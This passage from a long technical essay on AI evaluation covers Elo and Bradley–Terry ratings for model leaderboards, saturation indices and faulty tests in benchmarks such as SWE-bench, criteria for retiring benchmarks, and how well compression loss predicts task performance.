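| B over D | 47 of 58 | 45.5 |

With A set at 1000 on the Elo scale, B is rated 1272, C 1131 and D 1049. A has the lowest rating even though it won 66 comparisons, more than C or D, because tasters compared it far more often and mostly with B, the favourite. Nobody compared C with D, but the fit predicts that C would beat D 62% of the time.

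The fit reproduces each product's total wins exactly, even if the model is wrong, so a poor fit shows up only in the results of individual pairs. Here those results agree with the model closely enough that Bradley sees no reason to doubt it. In Bradley's experience, when the model did fail, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

### A score needs a pool and an anchor

Adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change any prediction, so the results determine only the differences between ratings. Whoever runs the system has to choose the overall level of the ratings. Bradley and Terry made the worths add up to 1. Elo kept the chess tradition of putting a strong club player at 2000, and said other numbers would have worked as well. A rating of 1500 has no meaning unless the reader knows which competitors are in the pool and what anchors the scale.

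A poor choice of anchor can create false trends. Suppose the organisers always keep the pool's average rating at 1000. If they add a fifth model 500 points below the average of the first four, those four each gain 100 points without having changed. Fixing the rating of one unchanging model prevents this.

Chess has the opposite problem, in that the ratings of players whose skill is stable drift downwards unless the organisers add points. Each game only transfers points from one player to another, and players tend to leave the pool stronger, and so with more points, than when they entered it. Elo compared this drift to falling prices under the gold standard.

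Ratings can record progress only as a gap between new and old models on the same scale, so if every model in a pool improved equally, no rating would change. The new and old models don't have to face each other directly. Arpad Elo calculated ratings for nine chess masters from 342 games played between 1846 and 1862, and three of the nine also linked the group to the next generation of players. He used such links to extend ratings across more than a century. A chain of intermediate models can connect GPT-3 to a model from 2026 in the same way, which fixed tests rarely allow.

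Chaining comparisons between models relies on the rule that odds multiply. Two steps of 400 points, each at odds of 10 to 1, imply odds of 100 to 1 between the strongest and weakest models. Checking this directly would take hundreds of comparisons between those two models to see the weaker one win even a few times.

### Unbeaten models

The scale has no maximum, but a model that wins every comparison has no finite rating. Suppose it beats an opponent with a known rating ten times out of ten. The chance of this result is 39% if the model's rating is 400 points higher than the opponent's, 91% if it is 800 points higher and 99% if it is 1,200 points higher. A larger lead always makes the result more likely, so the maximum-likelihood rating is infinite. Elo's formula for rating a player from a single event also fails at a score of 100%.

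The same problem can affect groups. Finite ratings exist only if, for every way of dividing the competitors into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states this condition in terms of a network of wins. If five new models beat all the old ones every time, the results can be used to rank the new models against each other but not to measure their lead over the old ones.

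Newman's remedy is a prior, an assumption about the ratings before any games. It treats every probability of beating an average player, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, which has the same effect as giving each competitor one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average player. A model that wins all ten of its games against average opponents is then rated about 417 points above average, and one that wins all of a hundred games is rated about 802 above. The ratings are finite, but the difference between them comes entirely from the number of games. Similarly, METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was imprecise because the model failed too few tasks.

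### How ties and weak judges create a ceiling

An easy set of prompts can hide a large difference in ability. Suppose that 80% of the prompts are so easy that both models answer perfectly, and judges call these comparisons ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the better model earns 40 points per 100 prompts from the ties and at most 20 more from the rest. Its score cannot exceed 60%, so its measured lead cannot exceed

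$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 70 \text{ points}$$

Smaller leads shrink too, as the last column below shows for a model that would lead by 100 points if every prompt were hard.

| Share of prompts that end in ties | Largest possible lead | Measured lead if the lead on hard prompts is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 100 |
| 50% | 191 | 49 |
| 80% | 70 | 19 |
| 90% | 35 | 10 |
| 95% | 17 | 5 |

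Elo-style ratings can saturate, as fixed tests do. As models improve, more prompts become easy for all of them, and rating leads shrink even if the models' differences on hard prompts stay the same.

More votes can still show which model is better, but the number needed depends on how judges treat equally good answers. If all the prompts are hard, about 45 independent comparisons are enough for a 100-point lead to equal its 95% margin of error. If judges call 80% of the comparisons ties, it takes about 240. If they have to pick a winner in those comparisons and choose at random, it takes about 1,220, because the random choices add noise as well as shrinking the lead.

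The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. Zermelo handled them by counting every game twice and treating a draw as one win and one loss. Glickman warns that this makes the ratings look more precise than they are, because it doubles the apparent amount of data. *Paired comparisons with ties* explains a 1977 extension that adds a separate parameter for how often ties occur. With two models, the gap between them then depends only on the decisive comparisons, so the 100-point lead reappears. But it now describes only the prompts on which judges saw a difference and no longer gives the expected score over all prompts.

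Judges who cannot recognise the better answer create the same ceiling. If they see the difference in only 20% of pairs and guess in the rest, a model whose answers are always better scores only 60% and leads by 70 points. A judge who picks the worse answer 10% of the time limits the lead to 382 points, however good the better model is. Controlled tests have measured how inconsistent machine judges are, but a small lead could reflect either poor judgement or similar answers, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which.

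The 46-point spread among Arena's top 15 models in early 2026 may mean that the models are nearly equal, that the prompts are too easy, or that the voters miss the differences. Bradley (1953) pointed out a similar ambiguity in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation*. When a taste panel finds no difference between two products, the products may be alike or the tasters may not be sensitive enough to tell them apart.

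### When one strength is not enough

A single strength for each item can hide disagreement between judges, as an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper shows. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in only 1 of its 10 comparisons, while the second chose it in 7 of 10. The judges disagreed significantly about which diet was better, but their pooled results showed no significant difference between the diets.

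Pooling different kinds of task causes a similar problem. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo ratings use only the outcomes of games and ignore the task. Suppose one model beats another in 90% of comparisons on programming but loses 90% on poetry. It leads by 147 points if three-quarters of the prompts are about programming, and trails by 147 if three-quarters are about poetry.

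In the extreme case of rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict that each strategy has a 50% chance of winning against either of the others, although the winner is certain in every such game.

Balduzzi and colleagues found such a cycle among programs that play Go. They fitted ratings to seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. The "value" version of AlphaGo below used a network that evaluates positions, and the "policy" version used a network that proposes moves.

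| Result | Actual frequency | Elo prediction | mElo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from the researchers' first remedy, multidimensional Elo or mElo. In its simplest form, each player has a rating $r$ and two further numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

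$$r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

The last two terms can represent a cycle. If $a$ and $b$ are coordinates and rock, paper and scissors are equally spaced around a circle, these terms raise each strategy's predicted chance of beating one neighbour and lower its chance of beating the other.

Cycles also make ratings sensitive to duplicated opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three should have the same rating. If someone adds an exact copy of C, B gains a second easy opponent and A gains a second difficult one. Their method, which averages the log-odds, now rates B 400 points above A. A maximum-likelihood fit with equal numbers of games gives a gap of about 180 points, which still predicts that B beats A 74% of the time, when B actually loses 99% of those games. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the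 copy would not cause this bias, because B's results against every opponent would imply the same strength for B.

Their second remedy, Nash averaging, is designed to ignore copies. It finds a mixture of competitors that no other mixture can beat on average (a Nash equilibrium), choosing the most even one if there are several. Each competitor's rating is its average log-odds of winning against this mixture. In the example, A, B and C each get a third of the weight. When the copy of C is added, the two versions split C's third, and all the ratings stay equal.

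This protection has drawbacks. If one competitor beats all the others, it makes up the whole mixture, and the ratings depend only on results against it. The weights can also jump after a small change in the data, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may have good reasons to disagree with the weights. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* applies the method to tasks as well as competitors. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the resulting ratings may depend on just a few tasks and that users cannot give important tasks more weight. The 2023 paper also points out that people can still manipulate mElo by adding copies.

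### Consistent rankings that Elo gets wrong

Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even without a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies games that are transitive, meaning that whoever beats a player also beats everyone that player beats, but in which the odds do not multiply. Suppose that player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the only one who beats everybody. But when all pairs play equally often, the fitted ratings rank players by total score. Player 2 scores 1.40 and player 1 only 1.10, because player 2's large margin over player 3 outweighs the narrow loss to player 1. Elo therefore puts player 2 about 77 points ahead of player 1 and predicts that player 2 will win 61% of the games between them, when the true figure is 45%.

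Bertrand and colleagues propose a "disc rating" with two numbers per player, a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$. For transitive games, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)$$

The player with the greater strength is always the favourite, and the consistencies determine by how much. The example fits exactly with strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of about 0.08, 2.43 and 1.21. Player 1 is the strongest, but its very low consistency keeps all its games close to even.

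Bertrand and colleagues tested the method by hiding 20% of the pairings in tables of results from many games and predicting them from the rest. On average, the disc rating predicted the hidden results better than both Elo and mElo, and it used fewer numbers per player than mElo. It showed a fully transitive pattern among pairs of strong online chess players who had met more than 80 times. The video game StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. Two numbers are harder to turn into a leaderboard than one, and the researchers accept that the scores are difficult to interpret when a game has cycles.

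The tie ceiling also stops odds from multiplying as Elo assumes they do. Suppose three models all answer 80% of prompts perfectly. On the rest, the first always beats the other two and the second always beats the third. Counting a tie as half a win, every pairing ends 60 to 40, including the one between the first and the third. The fitted gap between those two is 70 points if the organisers compare only them, 94 if they compare every pair equally often, and 141 if they compare only neighbours in the ranking.

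## Detecting saturation from published leaderboards

The easiest place to look for saturation is a benchmark's leaderboard, a public table of models' scores. A benchmark may be saturated if its top scores have stopped rising or have bunched together. But faulty marking, a loss of interest among researchers or a temporary lack of progress can produce the same pattern, and the cause is seldom clear from the scores alone.

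### Three shapes of curve

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) was the first large study of benchmark saturation. It used results from Papers With Code, a public repository, to trace how the record score changed over time on 3,765 computer vision and language benchmarks. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. A clustering algorithm grouped 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks with longer histories (some benchmarks report several measures). The record rose steadily in 460 curves, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump in 241.

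A plateau can mean that the technology has stopped improving, that researchers have stopped trying, or that scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling. Ott and colleagues could not separate these cases from the curves, because they had no independent estimate of the ceiling for most benchmarks and measured each curve against its own best result. The 241 late jumps show how easy it is to misread a plateau. Some plateaus may also reflect missing data. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that the repository held only about a third of all record-setting results.

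### The saturation index

In a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues used the latest scores instead of the curve. They define a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to its ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant, and a new kind of model may make it useful again. The definition does not include human performance. Human baselines are often missing or unreliable, and a test can still separate models that have all passed the human score.

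The calculation uses the scores of the top five models, $s_1$ to $s_5$, and the number of test questions, $n$. It starts with an estimated standard error for each score:

$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

It then divides the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap, and converts the ratio $R$ into an index between 0 and 1:

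$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{SE(s_1)^2 + SE(s_5)^2}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Equal scores give an index of 1, and a gap much larger than the estimated noise gives an index near 0. The scale has five categories, and the last column below gives their boundaries as score gaps.

| Saturation | Index | Gap between first and fifth, in estimated standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | Up to 0.32 |
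| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | Below 0.01 | More than 2.15 |

The standard error uses the usual formula, but with an effective test size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, equal to the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as about 32. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the real sizes, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and therefore very low indices.

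### What the 60 benchmarks show

The researchers looked for text benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports published by major developers between 2022 and 2025. They added others, such as tests in several languages, to cover gaps, and left out any without a reasonably current leaderboard. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties, and a second person reviewed every entry.

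Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. The trend with age is not statistically significant on its own. Age and test size had the most consistent effects in a regression that included all the recorded properties, but with 60 benchmarks and so many overlapping properties, this is weak evidence that age itself causes saturation.

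The study also tested several supposed safeguards against saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options, and both groups were a reasonable size (31 and 28 benchmarks). Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

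It is unclear from Akhtar and colleagues' results whether private test sets, which developers cannot train on directly, help. They found no benefit and reject the idea that secrecy helps, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so a count of saturated benchmarks could not have shown a significant benefit.

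### The effect of the test-size rule

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the leading model scores 93% and the fifth scores 90%. The effective size is 31.6, the standard error of the gap is 7.0 points, and $R$ is 0.43. This gives an index of 0.83, which counts as high saturation. If the calculation uses all 1,000 questions instead, the standard error is 1.25 points and $R$ is 2.41, so the gap is significant by the study's 95% criterion of 1.96. The index falls to 0.003, which counts as very low saturation.

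The study's appendix gives figures for five benchmarks, which allow the same comparison on real data:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with real test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | Below 0.001 |
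| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | Below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench counts as saturated in the study although the gap between its first and fifth models is nearly three ordinary standard errors. The same can happen on any test with more than about 120 questions, because a gap that puts the index at exactly 0.7 is then significant by the ordinary formula.

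Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the results. When they used the real test size, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% remained in the same category. When they ignored test size, 23% stayed in the same category, and when they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% did. They conclude that the order is stable and that most moves were to a neighbouring category. That supports using the index to compare benchmarks with each other, but not the finding that nearly half are saturated, because a larger effective size lowers every index and a smaller one raises it.

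Using the real test size would not fix the index either, because the 1.96 criterion is meant for two models chosen in advance, and the index compares the best and worst of five. If all five models were equally good, chance alone would separate the first from the fifth by about 1.6 standard errors on average, and by more than 1.96 over a quarter of the time. With the real test size, a gap of 1.6 gives an index of about 0.07, so five equally good models would typically be classed as low-saturation. A test designed for the range of five scores requires a gap of 2.73 standard errors, and even the three-point gap in the worked example falls just short of that.

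Larger margins than the ordinary formula gives may be justified, because a leaderboard often mixes results from different prompts and settings. For a score of 90% on MMLU, the ordinary standard error is 0.25 points and the study's is 2.8. The study's figure is arguably more realistic, since prompt wording alone can shift MMLU scores by several points. But there is no reason to expect noise from prompts to depend on the square root of the number of questions. It would be better to run each model under several prompts and add the measured variation to the sampling error.

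The researchers found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, and they recommend making tests larger to keep them useful. But part of that association is built into the index. Top scores of 93% and 90% give an index of 0.94 on a test of 100 questions, 0.83 with 1,000 and 0.56 with 10,000, even though the gap between the scores is the same. Larger tests do reduce sampling error, so the advice is sound, but the regression is not independent evidence for it.

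### Near the ceiling, or only stuck

The definition of saturation requires scores close to the ceiling, but the index doesn't measure how close they are. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling, whatever its score. LiveBench, a test whose questions change regularly to limit contamination, has the highest index of the five benchmarks in the appendix, at 0.99, though its top models score only about 79%. The researchers describe this as stagnation. Their conference slides give another example, ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which models clustered below the ceiling until new designs scored higher.

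For a fixed gap, the index even falls as scores approach 100%, because sampling error is largest for scores near 50%. On a test of 1,000 questions, a three-point gap gives an index of 0.94 when the top scores are 50% and 47%, but 0.55 when they are 99% and 96%. The index therefore measures only how tightly the top scores cluster. Anyone using it to decide whether a benchmark is finished also needs an estimate of the highest achievable score, such as one based on the answer key's error rate.

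The index also ignores the three models in between. If a new model scores well above four tied models, the index drops sharply, even though the benchmark still can't separate those four.

### Evidence from single questions

Results for each question allow much sharper tests than total scores do. In the example with scores of 93% and 90%, suppose the two models disagree on only 50 of the 1,000 questions, and the leader is right on 40 of those. If the models were equally good, a split of 40 to 10 would be extremely unlikely, at more than four standard errors from an even split. If they instead disagree on 150 questions and split them 90 to 60, the leaderboard shows the same two scores, but the lead is only about 2.4 standard errors.

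*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should routinely publish item-level data. Researchers could then calculate each question's discrimination, or how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The simplest measure is the correlation between passing the question and scoring well on the rest of the test. A question that every model passes has no discrimination, and a saturated benchmark consists mostly of such questions. When strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong.

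*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses such patterns to pick out suspicious questions for experts to check, which takes far less work than reviewing the whole test. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) describes several alternatives, such as removing a question and seeing whether the test becomes more reliable. These methods come from educational testing, and the paper warns that AI benchmarks may not fit the assumptions behind them, because results are often sparse and marking errors can be systematic.

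A question can discriminate well between models and still be flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding problems in multiple-choice tests, reports that badly written questions and those with accidental shortcuts tend to discriminate more. A question can separate models because some of them cope better with a confusing sentence, which is probably not the skill that the test's creators wanted to measure. Contaminated questions tend to be easier and to discriminate less, as one would expect if every model has memorised the answers.

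### Noise between training checkpoints

Developers face a related problem when they train small models on different collections of text and use a benchmark to choose the collection for a large one. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) looks for a way to predict which benchmarks are reliable enough for this. It defines signal as the gap between the scores of the best and worst models of similar size, and noise as how much one model's score varies between checkpoints (versions saved during training) near the end of training, each divided by the average score. The score of one model with a billion parameters varied within a range of 1.7 points on a science test during its last 30 checkpoints.

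The researchers compared models trained on 25 collections of text and counted how often the collection that produced the better of two small models also produced the better of two large ones. The small and large models agreed more often on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise (a correlation of 0.79), while neither signal nor noise alone predicted agreement well. The saturation index also divides a gap by an estimate of noise, but it lacks this support because Akhtar and colleagues did not test it against any later outcome. Checkpoint noise also includes variation that sampling formulas miss. For example, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had little sampling error but varied a lot between checkpoints.

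Using more questions did not always help. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the whole test, and using only those 16 made choices between collections 2.6 percentage points more accurate. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may point to bad questions, since ten of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. That is only slightly more than the seven or so expected by chance.

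Replacing accuracy with bits per byte made a bigger difference. This score measures how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of the correct answer, so each benchmark becomes a small compression test. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8, and choices between collections improved on 90% of benchmarks. Much of the gain came on tasks that small models could hardly do, where accuracy stays near its floor. The experiment does not establish that the same change would separate frontier models near the ceiling. Outsiders could not easily test this, because they would need the probabilities that each model gives to the correct answer.

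### A plateau made by faulty tests

Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, slowed as the top score reached 80.9%, and faulty tests were a large part of the reason. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem calls for a Python tool to read type hints, but its tests need a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working fix with any other function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

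The audit found about 82 faulty problems. If no model could pass them, the practical ceiling would be about 84%, and they would account for 82 of the roughly 96 problems failed by a model scoring 80.9%. Epoch AI, by contrast, has described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. But even a modest error rate matters once models solve most of the sound problems, because most of the remaining problems are then faulty.

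Memorisation, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

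The plateau soon ended. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gave a score of 93.9%, above the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. A model with that score fails only about 30 problems, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too strict. Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

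A leaderboard can look healthy even when its benchmark is flawed. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, without the bunching or flattening that would suggest a problem. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An automated review with a final human check had identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

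### When to retire a benchmark

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to retire a benchmark:

- Scores are close to the ceiling.
- Models have seen the test data.
- The mix of questions is unbalanced, so a model can score well by always giving the most common answer.
- Too many answers in the key are wrong.
- The task no longer matters.
- The test rests on assumptions that no longer hold.
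- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

They offer these as guidance without numerical thresholds, and they distinguish retiring a whole benchmark from repairing it. Wrong answers and leaked questions may only need to be corrected or replaced, while an irrelevant task usually means the whole benchmark should be retired. In either case, they want a public notice that names the affected version, suggests an alternative and explains how to read past scores. They would also let government agencies and industry bodies retire benchmarks, because some creators no longer work on theirs and developers have little incentive to drop a test that makes their models look good.

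SWE-bench Verified shows why repair may not be enough. Removing the 82 faulty problems would leave 418. A model that scored 80.9% without passing any of the faulty problems would score about 97% on the rest, so the repaired benchmark would be close to saturated. Models could also have memorised the remaining solutions.

Tightly clustered scores are not enough reason to retire a benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out that clustering does not make a benchmark invalid, but does weaken conclusions drawn from small differences. It cites an earlier review of 445 benchmark papers, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A sensible first step is to publish error margins and question-level results, then check the questions that the best models still fail. If most of those questions are faulty, the benchmark has little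 left to measure at the frontier, but if they are sound, it is worth keeping.

The decision also depends on which models people want to compare. Leading developers no longer report MMLU, but it still works well for small models. In Heineman and colleagues' tests, MMLU accuracy at 150 million parameters correctly predicted 89% of the time which of two training datasets would do better at a billion parameters. Scoring the same questions in bits per byte raised this to 92%.

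## Does better compression go with better performance?

No theorem ties a given log loss to a given skill, so evidence for a link must come from experiments. Researchers measure many open models' loss on the same text, run the models on the same tasks and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. Lower loss means better compression, so a correlation near −1 means that the models that compress best also perform best, while one near 0 means that loss is no guide to performance.

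### From images to benchmark scores

Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla 70B compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, early evidence that compression reflects more than familiarity with the training text. The figures below show compressed size as a percentage of the original, without counting the model. They come from the paper's main table, which gives somewhat larger sizes than its abstract.

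| Model | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 10.2% | 54.7% | 23.6% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The small Transformer more than doubled the size of the photographs and speech, while larger Chinchilla models compressed all three kinds of data better than smaller ones. The Chinchilla models had probably seen no images or audio in training, so Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its current input. The researchers did not compare compression with benchmark scores.

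In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared compression with benchmark scores for 31 open base models and 12 benchmarks. They measured compression in bits per character, using recent web pages for knowledge and common sense, GitHub projects for coding, and academic papers for mathematics. Every model could use the same amount of preceding text. Models that compressed better tended to score higher, with an overall correlation of −0.93 between bits per character and average benchmark score. A straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95.

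The overall correlation is based on at most 19 of the models Huang and colleagues tested, all general-purpose and from nine series, because they tested specialised coding and mathematics models only in their own fields. If those 19 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.82 to −0.97. The true uncertainty is larger, because models in the same series share much of their design and training data.

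A few models did not fit the line. Alibaba's three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. They also predicted even the hardest words of two mathematics benchmarks unusually well, a sign that they had seen the questions in training, so Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics correlation. DeepSeek's coding models also scored above the line, but Huang and colleagues kept them in because there was no similar evidence that they had seen the test questions. A compression score on unrelated text can therefore help identify models trained on the test, although removing outliers also makes the remaining correlation look stronger.

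The correlation also depends on how much the models differ. If their predicted scores had only a quarter of the spread in Huang and colleagues' sample, with the same line and the same 3.1-point scatter around it, the correlation would weaken to about −0.53. Compression can therefore separate weak models from strong ones very well but still rank the few strongest models poorly.

### Which text to compress

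Huang and colleagues found much weaker correlations when the text did not match the task, such as between mathematics scores and compression of web pages. MMLU scores correlated more strongly with compression of textbooks (−0.93) than of web pages (−0.89). For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers gave a stronger correlation than either alone.

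A low loss on one kind of text does not ensure a low loss on another. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, such as individual Reddit forums and programming languages. One model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlapped with it. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have produced a perplexity of only about 50,000.

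Such gaps don't necessarily reflect knowledge of the subject. Magnusson and colleagues point out that collections can differ because of how the text was processed rather than how it was written. They trained six models of the same size on different collections and found that training only on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, gave inconsistent results on some kinds of text. They also found that a small number of very common tokens accounted for most of the loss, so a lower loss may mostly reflect better prediction of ordinary words.

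The text must also be new to every model. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) compares 14 models on text from before and after each one's training cutoff. Many compressed the later text much worse, though Mistral and Llama 2 declined less. Memorization of the older text is one likely reason, but later text can also be harder to compress because it mentions new people and events.

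Uncheatable Eval (2024), an open project, uses text from the previous week or two to keep test data from leaking into training data. Its *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* covers 14 categories, including code, academic papers, news and fan fiction. Lower scores are better, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 3.1 on C++ code and 9.1 on English fan fiction. Because scores can differ this much between categories, the average depends heavily on which ones are included.

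New text soon becomes old enough that it can appear in the training data of later models. Huang and colleagues used text from 2023, but some of their models came out in 2024, so the dates alone do not rule out that those models had trained on it. A long-running record needs new text at intervals, and someone has to rerun the old models on it to keep the scores comparable. This need not take much text, since in Huang and colleagues' tests on knowledge, the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million characters.

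Programmers often copy old code into new projects, so a recent date does not guarantee that the code is new. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, collected projects created between May and November 2024 and removed duplicates and near-duplicates. They also tried to exclude anything that a language model had written or edited, because such code might favour models from the same family. This gets harder as AI writes more of the published code.

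### Predicting single skills

Averages over many tasks can hide very different patterns. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Such an ability cannot be predicted just by extending the smaller models' results. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) redefined emergence in terms of loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text.

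Models with equal loss performed about equally well on 12 tasks, whatever their size. On eight of them, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Testing only models with higher loss would have given no sign of this improvement.

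Some researchers attribute such jumps to pass/fail marking, which can hide gradual progress towards a correct answer. Du and colleagues checked this on the two exams by measuring the probability that models gave to the correct option, and found that the trend changed at the same loss. This is evidence that marking does not fully explain the jumps, at least on these tests. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and tokenizer, so other developers cannot assume it holds for their models.

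*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied too much to forecast or showed no trend. The results also depended on details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, gave an irregular pattern in one study and a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of loss.

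Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, which consists of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. Among models with the same loss on C4 text, those trained on RedPajama were better at answering questions in conversation, but among models with the same loss on code, those trained on C4 were better. This is probably because models trained on web pages predict code poorly, so a C4 model that matches a RedPajama model's loss on code has to be stronger in other ways.

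Averaging makes forecasts more reliable. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that task results varied much more than loss between versions of a model, but the same training setting was usually best on both. Xuyang and colleagues likewise found a clearer relationship across several coding tasks than for any single type of task. They first gave each model a little extra training on answer formats, because some base models lost marks for leaving answers blank or formatting them wrongly.

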